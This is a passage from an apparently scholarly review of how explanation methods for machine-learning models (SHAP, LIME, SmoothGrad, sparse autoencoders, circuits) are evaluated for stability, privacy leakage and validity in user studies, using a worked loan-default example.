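A method can have a large estimate even when its explanations are correct. In the invented model described earlier, the risk of default stays at 40% up to an income of $30,000 and then falls by 3 percentage points per $1,000. A method that reports the slope at each applicant's own income correctly gives 0 for an applicant earning $29,900 and −3 points per $1,000 for one earning $30,100. With income in thousands of dollars, the ratio of the difference in slopes to the difference in incomes is 3 divided by 0.2, or 15, and it grows without limit as the two incomes approach $30,000 from either side.

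Averaging over a wider neighbourhood makes them more alike. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the slopes. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) contains a proof that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad, and of a continuous version of LIME, is at most

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the width of the noise. With a width of $1,000, the limit for the income model is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. SmoothGrad would then report slopes of about −1.4 and −1.6 for the two applicants. These are consistent, but neither is close to the true slope of 0 or −3. The explanations have become more consistent and less sound.

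The formula also implies that a model with gentler slopes gets more consistent explanations from the same method. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves similar guarantees for several methods, including SHAP. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares image classifiers that differ only in how they were trained. Some learnt to place images with the same label close together in their internal representation, and the heatmaps explaining these models tended to change less when the researchers altered the images slightly. A fact sheet that reports a consistency score therefore needs to name the model as well as the method.

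Some newer metrics try to account for the model's behavior. Conti and colleagues describe a family of measures by Agarwal and colleagues that compare the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output. The output version does not penalize a method for a large change in the explanation when the prediction also changes sharply. It would still penalize the correct explanations of the two applicants above, because their predicted risks are nearly equal, at 40% and 39.7%.

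### Equally accurate models that use different features

Retraining can change an explanation because the new model works differently, even if it predicts equally well. On the Lending Club data's terms (13% interest over three years), a $10,000 loan has a monthly instalment of about $337, and the instalment rises in proportion to the loan. Suppose model A adds 0.6 percentage points of risk for every $1,000 of loan, and model B adds 0.6 points for every $33.70 of instalment. Both models give the same prediction for every loan on these terms. For a loan $20,000 above average, SHAP with its usual treatment of missing features attributes 12 percentage points of risk to the loan amount in model A and to the instalment in model B.

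Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting a feature's importance as a range over such a set, and they call this range model class reliance. In the loan example, the instalment's importance ranges from zero to the full effect of the loan's size.

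Neural networks can differ like this even when the data, design and settings are the same, because training involves random choices. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five data sets. They varied the initial weights, the order of the training data and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), first one at a time and then all together. They compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class, so that differences in the predictions would not affect the result.

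The networks often gave the same answer using different features. On the three tabular data sets, varying the initial weights generally reduced agreement on the top features more than other sources of randomness did. On the two image data sets, the source of randomness mattered less. A larger set of near-optimal models (the Rashomon set) did not necessarily mean more disagreement between their explanations, so an author cannot infer consistency across retrained models from the size of that set.

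When explanations differ between retrained models, some of the difference may come from randomness in the explanation method. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed with SHAP's settings fixed, then varied the seed for SHAP's background sample with the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than SHAP's sampling on the smaller data sets, such as one of 988 German credit applications, but less on two data sets of about 45,000 people each. The separation was imperfect because SHAP's seed did not control one source of randomness inside Kernel SHAP. Even so, a lender with a large data set could wrongly blame retraining for differences that a bigger background sample would reduce.

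The ranking of models by consistency can also depend on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared explanations of chest X-rays from an early and a late stage of training. They used 2,430 images that all three of their networks had classified correctly at both stages, and measured how far the highlighted areas overlapped (1 is a perfect match):

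| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 is the most consistent according to one method and DenseNet201 according to the other. These figures come from continued training, so they do not measure how much separately trained networks would differ.

A lender could manipulate explanations by training many equally accurate models and deploying one whose explanations emphasise income over age. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this "explanation hackability" and proposes measuring it by how much near-optimal models agree on which features are important. An auditor who sees only the deployed model and its explanations cannot tell that the lender chose it this way.

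### Seeds and samples in language-model research

Researchers who study the internals of language models face similar problems, although most of their tests keep the language model fixed. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as percent signs after numbers. Some researchers hope to list every feature of a model so that they can check, for example, that it will never lie.

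Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders to maximize similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its match pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. Those for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, an average of about 35% of each autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

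Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no close counterpart in the other autoencoder. A single training run can therefore miss features that a person would recognise. The overlap was greater with an older type of autoencoder and after longer training, but it fell as the number of features grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activity but does not give a complete list of what the model uses. Under the fact sheet's definitions, the incomplete overlap is a failure of stability because the language model being explained never changed.

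Features that don't reappear when an autoencoder is retrained may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the unstable ones barely affected how well the autoencoder reproduced the model's activity, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they are active.

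Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the model's internal space, although the runs divide this region along different axes. This overlap is somewhat reassuring, but it does not justify treating any one of these features as a unit that the model uses.

Circuits depend on the examples used to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three small language models on three tasks, including the one about Mary and John. They drew 100 new sets of examples at random from each original set and searched for a circuit in each, without changing the model. The average Jaccard index between the circuits' connections was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an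 average index of 0.799.

Changing the search settings sometimes had a far greater effect. On a task about choosing a later year, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only 3, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The two circuits were almost equally faithful, with outputs that differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of examples. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled data sets.

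Some of this variation may be real, because the same task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different variants of one task can share few connections. It proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process alike and finding a circuit for each group. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher agreement for image models, with an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 runs. Those runs differed in their random seeds, whereas Méloux and colleagues drew new sets of examples, so the two results do not conflict.

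None of these experiments shows whether a language model retrained from a new seed would develop the same circuit. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), researchers usually do not know this about the circuits they find in GPT-2 small. The paper cites work by Rivière and Trott in which the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses were in different layers depending on the seed.

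### Parameter-randomisation tests

A method can achieve perfect retraining consistency by ignoring the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the explanation at each stage with the original. If a method describes what the network has learnt, its explanations should change substantially.

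Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from a network's later layers, passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back to the pixels, failed. Its images stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a model. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar, but the correlation fell to about zero when the ranking included the scores' signs.

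In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. The shuffled labels had no real relationship to the images, so the network's explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation's explanations still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily mistake them for sensible ones.

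The outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture shows only a digit on a blank background, a good explanation and an edge detector will both highlight the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and gave visibly different results for a random one, so both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that how the tester randomises the weights may also affect the result. A failed test is therefore good evidence about a method on images like those tested, but weaker evidence about the method in general.

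Passing the test does not show that an explanation method is sound either. A program that used the network's weights to generate random scores would change its output at every stage without explaining anything.

### Explaining the model or the phenomenon

Sokol and Flach justify S3 by arguing that modelling is meant to capture the phenomenon behind the data, such as people's ability to repay loans, so an explanation should ideally reflect that phenomenon and not an artefact of one model. But when a model has such an artefact, soundness (U1) requires the explanation to reflect it. A sound explanation of model B has to include the instalment, even if the next training run produces model A. Sokol and Flach do not mention this conflict in their discussion of trade-offs.

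The randomisation test does not by itself contradict retraining consistency, because a network with random weights is useless and nobody expects it to rely on the same features as a good one. The two requirements conflict only when both models are accurate but use different features.

SHAP can satisfy either demand, depending on how it handles missing features. The usual shortcut fills them in independently of the known features and gives models A and B different scores. The alternative fills in values that are realistic given the known features. Because the amount and the instalment determine each other, whichever becomes known first raises the expected risk by the full 12 points, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 6 points in both models. These scores stay the same after retraining, but they attribute half the effect in model A to the instalment, which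 model A does not use.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. In its two examples, being true to the model works better for credit risk, and being true to the data works better for biological discovery. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a similar distinction. Someone debugging an image classifier needs to know whether it relies on background noise, so the explanation should include the noise. Someone who wants to understand what the images show needs an explanation that leaves the noise out, which may have to be more robust than the model.

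When an applicant asks why a model refused her, the explanation should be faithful to that model. The same applies when an auditor checks a model for discrimination. If only one of several equally accurate models uses age, an explanation of that model that matched the explanations of the others would hide its use of age. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) treats it as a merit when explanations reveal the differences between such models.

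A biologist who uses a model to find genes involved in a disease is interested in the disease more than the model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites work on cancer data in which different types of classifier reached similar accuracy with substantially different top-ranked genes. Reporting the top-ranked genes from only one model would therefore be misleading, even if the explanation of that model were perfect. The biologist can instead train many models, explain each one soundly and report how much each gene's importance varies.

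The same approach could help an applicant who plans to reapply in a year, by which time the lender may have retrained its model. The lender could train several models now and tell her which changes would have made all of them approve her. She would still need the explanation from the deployed model to understand or contest the refusal.

Under S3, low agreement between retrained models therefore counts against a method only if the models rely on the same features, which a tester can arrange with artificial data or simple models. For high agreement to count in the method's favour, its explanations must also change when what the model relies on changes.

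### Implementation invariance

People who want explanations to follow the model may still want them to ignore how a programmer built it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs. An attribution method is implementation invariant if it always gives identical scores for two such networks. For example, if one network doubles a number by multiplying it by two and another by adding it to itself, this difference should not affect the explanation.

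Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLift and LRP, which pass scores back through a network layer by layer, lack it because they replace the gradient at each step with a ratio of finite changes, and the result can depend on the intermediate steps. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the model's outputs, so they meet the requirement apart from sampling error.

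Implementation invariance is a much weaker demand than retraining consistency. Models A and B agree on every loan the lender could make on its usual terms, but they are not functionally equivalent. They would predict different risks for a large loan with an average instalment, and SHAP's usual shortcut creates such inputs. Two separately trained networks will almost never agree on all inputs, so a lender can't use a proof of implementation invariance to predict how retraining will affect its explanations. The requirement is also unsuitable for circuits, which are meant to describe how a network computes its output and should differ if two networks compute the same output differently.

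### The same words with different meanings

Authors use "stability" and "consistency" in nearly opposite ways. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) uses "identity" to mean that identical inputs must get identical explanations, and "stability" to mean that similar inputs must get similar ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the requirement for similar inputs "robustness" in the paper that introduced their estimate, and "stability" in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) extends "robustness" to changes in the input, the model and the settings. Arrighi and colleagues take "continuity" and "consistency" from a list called Co-12, but left consistency out of their evaluation because the Rashomon effect makes it unrealistic to expect agreement between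 models.

| Source | Same input, same model | Similar inputs, same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokol and Flach | stability | consistency | consistency |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | – | robustness or stability | – |
| Conti and colleagues | stability | – | – |
| Stefanowski | identity | stability | – |
| Arrighi and colleagues | – | continuity or robustness | consistency |
| *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* | – | robustness | robustness |
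| Elangovan and Ting | – | – | stability |
| FDA researchers, as cited by Elangovan and Ting | – | consistency | – |

The consistency property that Lundberg and Lee proved for SHAP limits how scores may respond to a change in the model, but it does not guarantee similar scores for similar applicants or across retrained models. Because "consistent" can refer to any of these properties, an author who fills in S3 should state what varied and what stayed fixed.

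## Explanation quality, information leakage and misuse

An explanation can be sound, stable and consistent and still mislead an applicant if the training data contained almost nobody like her. S4, explanation quality, is meant to identify such cases. Sokol and Flach want explanations to list their sources of uncertainty, such as low model confidence, a lack of similar training cases, or reliance on synthetic data. According to their LIME sheet, LIME accounts for neither the model's confidence nor the distribution of the training data.

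### Wrong predictions, unreliable explanations and unusual inputs

An explanation can be right even when the prediction is wrong, though Sokol and Flach argue that nobody should expect a sensible explanation of a poor prediction. Suppose that only 5% of trainee nurses earning $25,000 default. The invented income model described earlier predicts a 40% risk for them, which is badly wrong. "You would have been approved with an income of $35,700" is still an accurate explanation, and a refused nurse needs it to contest the decision.

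Conversely, the model may be right about another applicant while LIME gives income a different coefficient on each run because it uses too few altered copies of the applicant's data.

Now suppose that an applicant earns $3 million, and nobody in the training data earned more than $300,000. The model estimates a 10% risk. The explanation that a slightly lower income would have made no difference is true of the model and perfectly repeatable, but neither it nor the prediction rests on evidence about such people. The model's output doesn't reveal this, because an applicant earning $50,000, with thousands of similar borrowers in the data, would get the same 10%. The lender would have to count the similar cases separately.

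A single quality score would not show which of these problems an applicant faces. The nurses need a better model, the unstable explanation needs more copies, and the millionaire's application needs human review.

Counterfactuals need particular care because they can describe very rare kinds of people. Suppose a lender refuses a 23-year-old with a two-year credit history, and the model would have approved her with a 14-year history, which would mean she started borrowing at age nine. Perhaps two of the 50,000 training loans went to people like that, while 900 went to people like her who earned $4,000 more. If the higher income would also have reversed the decision, it is the better explanation, though both counterfactuals are true of the model. Printing the two counts beside the counterfactuals would meet this part of S4.

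### Intervals for LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that put an interval around each score. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP treat the model's output for an altered copy $z$ as a linear function plus an error:

$$f(z) = \phi^{T} z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

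Here $\phi$ holds the feature scores and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight, so copies with low weight may have larger errors. The method starts from vague assumptions about $\phi$ and $\sigma^2$ and updates them with the model's outputs to get a probability distribution for each score. The interval is the range that holds 95% of this distribution. The centre of the distribution is the score that LIME or Kernel SHAP would give with the same copies and weights, so the intervals add information without changing the explanation.

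For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the scores LIME gave using 100 perturbed copies of the record contradicted those it gave using 2,000. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped with 100 copies, which showed that the ranking of features was still unsettled. With 2,000, being female was clearly the most important feature.

Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by calculating them from 100 copies and counting how often they contained the scores obtained from 10,000. The ideal figure is 95%. Across 13 sets of test cases, it ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. BayesSHAP's intervals were too narrow on both sets of personal data, COMPAS and German credit.

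This check treats the result of a longer run of the same method as the truth, so the intervals predict where the scores would settle with more copies. They don't measure how well a linear surrogate describes the model. For example, the lending model approves only when A and B are both high. As the number of equally weighted copies grows, the scores settle at 0.5 each and their intervals shrink to zero, but the surrogate's output remains off by 0.25 in every case.

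The error term $\epsilon$ does capture this misfit. Slack and colleagues summarise it by the probability density of $\epsilon$ at zero, which they interpret as the density for a perfect fit. In the lending example, this density would be about 1.6, although the surrogate is never exactly right. It can help to compare explanations, but it is not a probability.

The intervals also don't reflect uncertainty about which settings to use for the method. For Loan 1, BayesSHAP could give the loan amount a large score with a tight interval when the baseline is the average applicant, and a score near zero, also with a tight interval, when the baseline is similar approved applicants. The intervals don't cover the accuracy of the prediction, the number of similar training cases or how realistic the altered copies are either, so an author who cites them under S4 still has most of the entry to fill in.

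### Copying a model through its explanations

S1 (information leakage) and S2 (explanation misuse) are closely linked because what an explanation reveals about a model can help someone copy or game it. Counterfactuals for rule-based models tend to reveal exact thresholds, as Glass-Box's answers do. Sokol and Flach note that an explanation of a nearest-neighbour model can reveal real training records. An ante-hoc explanation may disclose the model itself, whereas a local post-hoc explanation discloses only the model's behaviour near one input.

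Decisions leak information even without explanations. Someone who knows that the income model's threshold lies between $20,000 and $40,000 can locate it to within $100 in eight applications, by halving the range each time. A counterfactual gives it in one. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, therefore measure leakage as the difference that the explanation makes:

$$\Delta = M(\text{prediction and explanation}) - M(\text{prediction only})$$

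$M$ is the attacker's success, given the same background knowledge and number of queries in both cases. Many of the studies added explanations and also changed the attack, so their results do not isolate this difference.

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. In another, a copy built from 1,000 counterfactuals agreed with the original on about 93% of census records. With LIME and SHAP scores, 100 queries were enough to closely copy a logistic regression for breast cancer, but pixel-level scores helped little in copying an image model. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no family of explanations is always unsafe.

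According to the LIME sheet, it is very unlikely that anyone could exploit several LIME explanations together, because each comes from a different local surrogate. The breast cancer result is evidence against this, at least for simple models. People other than the recipients can also misuse explanations. Sarpong and Commey note that manipulation can make an explanation look harmless when the model is not.

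### Traces of the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether attributions help the attacker. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to those records barely affect the output. As a result, the gradient scores for training records are often smaller and more even than those for new records.

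Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gradient scores did better than guessing on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays. The models had largely memorised these data, with accuracy of 100% and 98% on training records but only 75% and 52% on new ones. The attack failed on census data and on diabetic patients, where the models did about as well on new records as on old ones. It also failed on images, because the scores varied too much from one image to another. When the attacker also knew the model's error on each record, Shokri and colleagues detected no benefit from adding the explanation.

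Attacks using LIME's scores never did better than guessing, but the tests were small because LIME is slow. Gradient scores also failed on the shopping data in tests of this size, so LIME's result there is weak evidence that it is safe. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME resists the attack because its altered copies are unlike real data, a problem that also affects deletion tests. They consider this a flaw because an explanation should reflect a model's memorisation of its training data, so on this view LIME protects privacy partly by being less sound.

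Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, found much more leakage from image classifiers. They measured the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. Guessing would identify 0.1%. These are their results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Method | Standard attack | Stronger attack | Stronger attack, no shared images | Stronger attack after protection |
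|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37% | 10.26% | 4.6% | 0.12% |
| SHAP | 0.41% | 5.04% | 5.2% | 0.00% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52% | 4.88% | 5.2% | 0.34% |

Of 10,000 training images, the stronger attack on LIME would identify 1,026 and the standard attack 37. This difference may overstate the stronger attack's advantage. Ben Hmida and colleagues prepared it with non-members from a different source than the members, so some of its success may come from telling the sources apart. They also used some of the model's own training images, except in the column without shared images, and chose the best of 20 random seeds.

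Even so, the LIME sheet's claim that the coefficients "do not leak any information" is too strong. The reason given is that the coefficients belong to the local surrogate, but the surrogate imitates a model that depends on its training data, so they can still carry information about that data. The only leak the sheet acknowledges comes from dividing columns into quartiles, which reveals comparatively little. A bin labelled "income up to $45,000" shows that about a quarter of the training applicants earned no more than that, but usually nothing about any one of them. A better entry would name the data and the attack used to test for leakage, and give the range of results.

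Explanations that show influential training examples are far riskier because they reveal the records themselves. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the whole training set for some high-dimensional data. The risk from counterfactuals varies more. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, an attack using the distance to the counterfactual identified 5.13% of training-set members in home-equity credit data at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it was close to guessing in several other cases.

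### What a report reveals about its recipient

An explanation can expose the applicant's own data to anyone else who reads it. With the short SHAP formula for linear models, a reader who knows a feature's weight and average can work backwards from its score:

$$x_i = E(x_i) + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

Suppose the average income is $60,000 and each extra $1,000 lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If an explanation shows that income adds 4 points to an applicant's risk, a reader can work out that she earns $50,000. With more complicated models the reconstruction is only approximate, but Oksuz and colleagues cite a study that demonstrated it on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The applicant's record does not have to be in the training data, so protecting those data does not help her.

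*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) describes a bank that refuses a 55-year-old applicant because she earns under $40,000 and is over 50. She knows her own age and salary, but an employee who reads the explanation learns about both. Deleting her age would not hide it if the explanation still mentioned her 30-year credit history. Allana and colleagues therefore want banks to show each explanation only to people who need it, and to give developers invented cases for debugging.

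### Protecting data without emptying the explanation

Sokol and Flach suggest giving fewer reasons, explaining aggregated data, blurring thresholds, or giving only a direction, such as "slightly more". They also mention k-anonymity, which makes each released record indistinguishable from at least $k-1$ others.

Each of these makes the explanation less useful to the applicant. If the lender rounds the income threshold of $35,700 up to $40,000, the advice remains true, but she may wait for a raise $4,300 larger than she needs. Rounding down to $35,000 would make the advice false. "Slightly more income" might help someone earning $35,000 but would mislead someone earning $20,000. Giving one counterfactual instead of six reveals less of the model, but the one she gets may require a change she cannot make. Oksuz and colleagues report that a varied set of counterfactuals, which helps applicants,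 also helps anyone copying the model.

Common protections also cover different people. Differential privacy, for example, adds randomness during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it leaves other routes open, as do the alternatives:

| Protection | Mainly protects | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | People in the training data | The applicant's own report; the model |
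| Clipping scores and adding noise | People in the training data | The model and the applicant, unless tested separately |
| Limits on queries | The model | Models that can be copied with few queries; stored reports |
| Access controls on reports | The applicant | Reports she shares; explanations that others derive from predictions |

Ben Hmida and colleagues reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% by tuning each method's settings or by clipping scores, removing small ones and adding noise. For LIME and SHAP, one change that helped was dividing images into fewer patches. They report that usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average, but they measured it by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A program that gave everyone the same explanation would leak nothing and score perfectly on this measure. An author who relies on such a result should measure soundness (U1) again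 after adding the protection.

Protecting the training process also has drawbacks. *Explanations Leak* (2026) calls for evaluating how privacy measures affect both explanations and predictions. Oksuz and colleagues cite evidence that differential privacy can move a model's decision boundary and make counterfactual advice harder to follow, and that practical settings can substantially damage both accuracy and explanations.

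Much of the conflict depends on who receives the explanation. Telling an applicant exactly why she was refused does not violate her privacy; the main risk is revealing the lender's model. Showing her the records of similar past borrowers, however, exposes those borrowers. An auditor may need to see more than an applicant, and Sokol and Flach accept that a system built for certification will usually reveal more than one built for customers. S1 and S2 therefore need separate answers for each audience.

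Shokri and colleagues found that explanations by example were especially likely to reveal the data of minorities, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model. If a lender withholds those records, applicants from the same minorities may get poorer explanations instead.

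## Validation by user studies and synthetic experiments

The last two entries on a fact sheet record tests of the explanation method in user studies (V1) or in synthetic experiments with simulated users, data or tasks (V2). Sokol and Flach want both kinds of test to resemble the setting where people will use the method. They do not prescribe a procedure, because researchers had not agreed on one, and they consider this lack of agreement one reason published methods are hard to compare.

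"Explainability Fact Sheets" warns of several mistakes in user studies. Participants who compare explanations should be able to reject them all. Everyone recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, can use a computer, which may not be true of everyone who would receive the explanations, such as loan applicants. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things, and the mere presence of an explanation can make a claim seem more likely. A study that only asks participants whether they understood may therefore give too favourable a result.

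### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Sokol and Flach take their classification of tests from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). An application-grounded evaluation measures whether explanations help people do their actual work, such as diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help people with the same task.

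A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, often with lay participants. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Sokol and Flach describe a test much like the prediction task, which they call "simultability". They label it V2, apparently by mistake, since it is a user study and belongs under V1.

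A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, instead of human participants. Deletion tests are also functionally grounded.

| Level | Example for a lender | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations | The explanations improve these officers' decisions | Whether they help applicants, or officers elsewhere |
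| Real people, simplified task | Volunteers use SHAP scores to predict the model's decisions about invented applicants | People can learn from the scores how the model behaves | Whether this leads to better lending |
| Proxy, no people | A program counts the features in each explanation | The explanations are short | Whether anyone understands them |

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. They think proxies work best once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation being evaluated, but may also be appropriate when a method is immature or a user study would be unethical. For example, a designer who uses brevity as a proxy for clarity needs evidence that shorter explanations are clearer. The music recommender experiment gives some reason to doubt that they are.

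As an example of a test on a real task, Sokol and Flach suggest comparing doctors' explanations of X-rays with an algorithm's. Read literally, this measures whether the algorithm agrees with doctors, not whether it helps them. Suppose a model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A sound explanation would highlight the label and so differ from every doctor's, but it would be very useful to the hospital because it would reveal the flaw in the model.

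### LIME's three simulated experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in 2016 with three simulations and three user studies. In the simulations, various classifiers sorted 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews into positive and negative. Each explanation could name up to ten words.

The first simulation tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses. The researchers trained logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average, for both types of model and both sets of reviews. This score, called recall, does not penalise extra words or wrong weights. If a tree used four words and LIME listed those four and six others, its recall would be 100%.

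The second simulation tested trust in individual predictions. The researchers labeled a random 25% of the words untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing all these words from the review changed the prediction. A simulated user who saw LIME's explanation distrusted the prediction if removing the untrustworthy words in the explanation changed the surrogate's output. Simulated users judged predictions more accurately with LIME than with three other methods, for all the classifiers tested.

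Part of this advantage came from the rules for when the simulated user distrusted a prediction. For two of the rival methods, which give no weights, a single untrustworthy word in the explanation was enough. One of these methods picked words at random, and ten random words have about a 94% chance of including at least one untrustworthy word ($1 - 0.75^{10}$), so its simulated user distrusted nearly every prediction. The third rival had the same rule as LIME, which makes that comparison fairer.

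In the third simulation, a simulated user had to choose the better of two random forests. The researchers added ten artificial words that were associated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of forests until they found some whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% while their test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The user treated every artificial word in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. Over 800 runs, the user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with a method that removes influential words one by one. LIME did best when an algorithm chose a varied set of reviews to explain rather than picking them at random.

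These simulated users recognised every bad word they saw and never misread an explanation. The simulations could show that LIME's explanations contained useful information, but not that people would find it.

### LIME's three user studies

The user studies began with the newsgroup classifier that had learnt to associate the word "Posting" with atheism. The researchers trained a second version after removing many such words by hand. The original classified 94.0% of newsgroup messages correctly, compared with 88.6% for the cleaned version. On 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism, the cleaned version did better, with 69.0% correct compared with 57.3% for the original.

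Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two classifiers' explanations of six messages, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each of the four combinations of explanation method and message selection had 100 participants. Most participants chose correctly in every combination, and more did so with LIME than with the word-removal method. But no group saw the messages without explanations, so the study does not show how much the explanations helped.

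In the second study, participants improved the original classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten explanations, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person without the words they had marked. Five more people then worked on each new classifier, and another five on each of the resulting classifiers, which produced 250 classifiers by the third round. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Participants removed about 200 words along each path when the messages were selected for variety, compared with 157 when they were selected at random. As in the first study, nobody did the task without LIME.

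The third study is the best known. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learnt to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky", to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again:

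| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The rise from 12 to 25 is still large, and the explanations highlighted the snow.

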